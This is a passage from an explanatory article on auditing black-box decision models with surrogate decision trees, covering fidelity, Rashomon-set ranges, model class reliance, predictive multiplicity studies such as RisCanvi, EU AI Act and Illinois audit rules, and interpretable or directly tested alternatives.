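4. Give fidelity separately for each group that matters to the audit, and say whether the tree's errors are mostly wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals. Small groups need extra queries. With 50 people, a measured fidelity of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 2.
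5. List the rival trees within the tolerance, grouped by the features they use. Refitting can't replace this step, because large samples keep selecting the same winner however close the others are.
6. Test each claim by querying the audited model directly.

The last step can rule out a tree that has passed all the others. In the earlier example, the lender's model refused recent arrivals, and a tree that split on credit history matched it on 98% of applicants. If the auditor lengthens applicants' short credit histories and changes nothing else, the tree's answer changes every time but the model's never does, so the model's refusals can't be based on credit history.

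The auditor should try each change on many different applicants, because a change may have no effect on some of them even if the model uses the feature being changed. For example, if a model rejects anyone with a low income or an earlier default, raising the income of someone who has also defaulted won't change the result. The altered applicants should also be plausible, since the model's output for a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history may be little evidence of how it treats real applicants.

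Auditors should also build the surrogate themselves. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) warn in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a high-fidelity surrogate chosen by the audited party can still understate a model's unfairness.

### Reporting a range

Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness across all surrogates with high fidelity. An auditor could do the same for anything calculated from a tree, and then claim only what is true of every tree in the set.

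Suppose every tree in the set matches the lender's model on at least 95% of men and 95% of women. One tree's approval rate is 14 percentage points higher for men than for women, another's is 6 points higher, and the rest are in between. The auditor can say that every tree approves men at a higher rate than women.

The range from 6 to 14 describes the trees, and the model's gap could be outside it. A tree that is wrong about 5% of each group can misstate the gap by up to 10 points, so the model's gap could be as small as 4 or as large as 16. An auditor who can query the model should count its approvals directly. A range across surrogate trees is more useful when the auditor has only old records, or when the question is about the explanation itself, such as whether every good tree needs a particular feature.

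#### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues developed a measure for that last question. For a model $g$, they define reliance on a feature as

$$MR(g) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(g)}{e_{\text{orig}}(g)}$$

where $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary average loss, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is its average loss when each case gets its value of that feature from another case chosen at random. This is the same shuffling measure that Rudin and colleagues used on the loan-default models. Model class reliance is its range across the Rashomon set:

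$$\left[\min_{g \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(g),\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR(g)\right]$$

In the original loan example, the income tree disagrees with the lender's model on 20 of 100 applicants, and the job-tenure tree disagrees on 21. Shuffling income makes the income tree refuse a random 40% of applicants. The model also refuses 40%, so the two now disagree on 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of applicants. The job-tenure tree doesn't use income, so shuffling income has no effect on it.

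| Tree | Mismatches | With income shuffled | Reliance on income | With job tenure shuffled | Reliance on job tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20% | 48% | 2.40 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Job tenure | 21% | 21% | 1.00 | 49% | 2.33 |

If these are the only two one-question trees within a percentage point of the best, reliance on income ranges from 1.00 to 2.40, and reliance on job tenure from 1.00 to 2.33. The auditor can say that every near-best tree uses either income or job tenure, but not that an explanation of the model must use income. With a tolerance of half a point, only the income tree would remain, and income would seem indispensable. The auditor should therefore report the range for several tolerances.

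Even a claim that holds in every near-best tree can be false of the model. In the earlier example with coarse residence bands, a one-point tolerance leaves only the credit-history tree in the set. Shuffling credit history raises that tree's mismatches from 2% to 32%, so the tree's reliance on credit history is 16, but the model doesn't use credit history.

An auditor with query access can check this by shuffling one feature at a time and querying the model again. Shuffling the exact length of residence would change 32% of the model's outputs, while shuffling credit history would change none.

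### Disagreement about individual people

An average over all applicants doesn't show which applicants the near-equal models disagree about. Three proposals from 2026 try to measure this. All three compare models that someone could have deployed, not surrogates of one model, so they mostly concern whether retraining would change a decision.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio for each person. It is the share of near-equal models on the losing side of the vote:

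$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of models that give each answer. If 30 of 100 models would refuse an applicant and 70 would approve, the ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, when the vote is tied. They also report the share of people whose ratio is above a chosen level, since a person with one dissenting model out of thousands is hardly a borderline case.

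To get the models, they retrain with different settings and on resampled records. In a test on US survey data, they trained 253 decision trees to predict whether people had jobs. Varying only the settings missed many of the conflicts that appeared when they also varied the records. However, they counted any tree within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy, 77.6%, as comparable. This generous cutoff probably increased conflict.

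A comparison with complete lists from TreeFARMS suggests that a modest number of models can be enough. On the COMPAS data, the full set of over two million trees gave conflicting predictions for 52% of people, and a set of 500 retrained trees did so for 48%. But Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio of zero may mean the search did not find the models that disagree.

An auditor could calculate the same ratio across near-best surrogate trees, but would have to interpret it differently because the audited model's answer for each applicant is already known. A high ratio would mean that the trees are a poor guide to that applicant's case, and that the auditor shouldn't use any one of them to explain it.

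#### Deciding which cases people should review

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use disagreement to decide which predictions a person should check. (They call this auditing, though it happens case by case while the system is in use.) For $M$ models and $S$ slightly altered copies $v_j$ of an input $x$, the consistency score is

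$$c(x) = \left|\bar{f}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\right|$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability from model $k$, and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average over the models. If the average is 0.80 and the small alterations move the predictions by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. Cases with low scores go to a person.

They tested the score on language models fine-tuned for four yes/no tasks, including income prediction and bank marketing. For each combination of task and model, they kept 100 versions with error rates within 3 percentage points of the best. The following results are for BERT, an older language model, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing:

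| Models used for the score | Wrong predictions that nobody reviewed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 40% |
| 3 | about 25% |
| All 100 | about 15% |

Around ten models did nearly as well as all 100, but the review workload was heavy. Banerjee and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of cases sent to people could exceed the error rate by up to 15 points, which here allows about a third of all cases to be reviewed. The score also can't flag mistakes that all the models make confidently.

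#### When the predictions agree and the reasons don't

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They used records of 17,542 releases to build simple scoring systems that add whole-number weights for up to 43 features. They found 78 systems with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

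In a test on 1,881 people released in 2019, two of the 78 systems picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the cut-off. But the weights varied considerably from one system to another.

This is reassuring for someone worried about arbitrary predictions, but less so for someone who wants to know the reasons for them. A conflict ratio or consistency score would show little wrong with most of these cases, even though the systems weigh a person's history differently. An auditor who claims to explain a prediction therefore needs to compare the systems' reasons as well as their predictions. Singh and Castillo suggest that the agreement may be unusually high because they required every system to have risk factors affect predictions in the expected direction and to have similar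 error rates across groups.

They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 systems produces, because they think doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the average for a single scoring system built without the search for equal error rates, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, changed only from 70.0% to 70.6%, so the policy mostly exchanged false alarms for missed reoffenders. The courts and the public, more than an auditor, should decide whether that is a good exchange.

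### What does the law require?

The EU AI Act sets accuracy and documentation duties for providers of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that these duties cover accuracy for individuals, because providers must document accuracy for "specific persons" and, "when appropriate", report it to the organisations using the system. They present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply. But the Act's wording also covers groups of persons, so a provider could plausibly comply with figures for groups. The technical standards that would settle the matter were unfinished when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote.

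For some systems, an outside organisation called a notified body has to assess compliance. Under Annex VII of the Act (reproduced online by SpringLex and Blue Note Logic), the body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand more tests, or run its own if the provider's are inadequate. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters on a reasoned request. That access would be enough for every step of the procedure above, but a lender's credit model would normally go through the provider's internal check instead.

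None of these provisions calls for a surrogate model. Article 86 of the Act comes closest. It gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation that made the decision, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

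Illinois has gone further on independent audits, but for a different kind of system. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the similar laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

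The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public disclosure. Those frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The audit report has to describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methodology. The Act doesn't require a surrogate or any other model explanation. An auditor who used one would have to describe it in the methodology, and the developer would have to publish the report with any permitted redactions.

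Auditors under both laws are therefore largely free to choose their technical methods, so neither law would stop them from presenting one unstable tree as the explanation.

### Doing without a surrogate

Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start. Singh and Castillo's scoring systems for Catalan prisons are a good example. An earlier outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi, the prisons' risk assessment tool, with CatBoost, which combines many small trees and is much harder to read. On the 2019 releases, the scoring systems averaged a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for CatBoost.

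If a prison adopted one of those scoring systems, an auditor could read off exactly how it arrived at each score. The 77 alternatives wouldn't make that account less true, since the prison wouldn't be using them. (The lowest-risk policy gives up some of this simplicity, because different prisoners get their scores from different systems.)

This is one tool in one prison system, and the data came as a form with a fixed list of features. The case for readable models is harder to make for images or free text. An auditor who has records of real outcomes can test the case for a readable model by training one and reporting how its accuracy compares with the black box's. The lender will have trouble arguing that it needs a black box that is no more accurate than a short scoring system.

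Direct tests of behaviour are the other main alternative, and they work on models that nobody can read. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model refuses elderly widowed tenants can write 3,000 varied applications from such tenants with good finances and count the refusals. If the model refuses none, the auditor can be 95% confident that it refuses no more than 0.1% of applications like these. A surrogate tree with 99% fidelity couldn't support nearly as strong a claim about such a small group.

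Direct tests can only check groups that someone has already thought of. An auditor who tested age, marital status and housing one at a time could easily miss a fault that depends on all three. Even the language model that found nearly all the planted faults in the stroke models had a prompt that named the types of fault. Surrogate trees can suggest combinations to test, even if the trees change at every refit.
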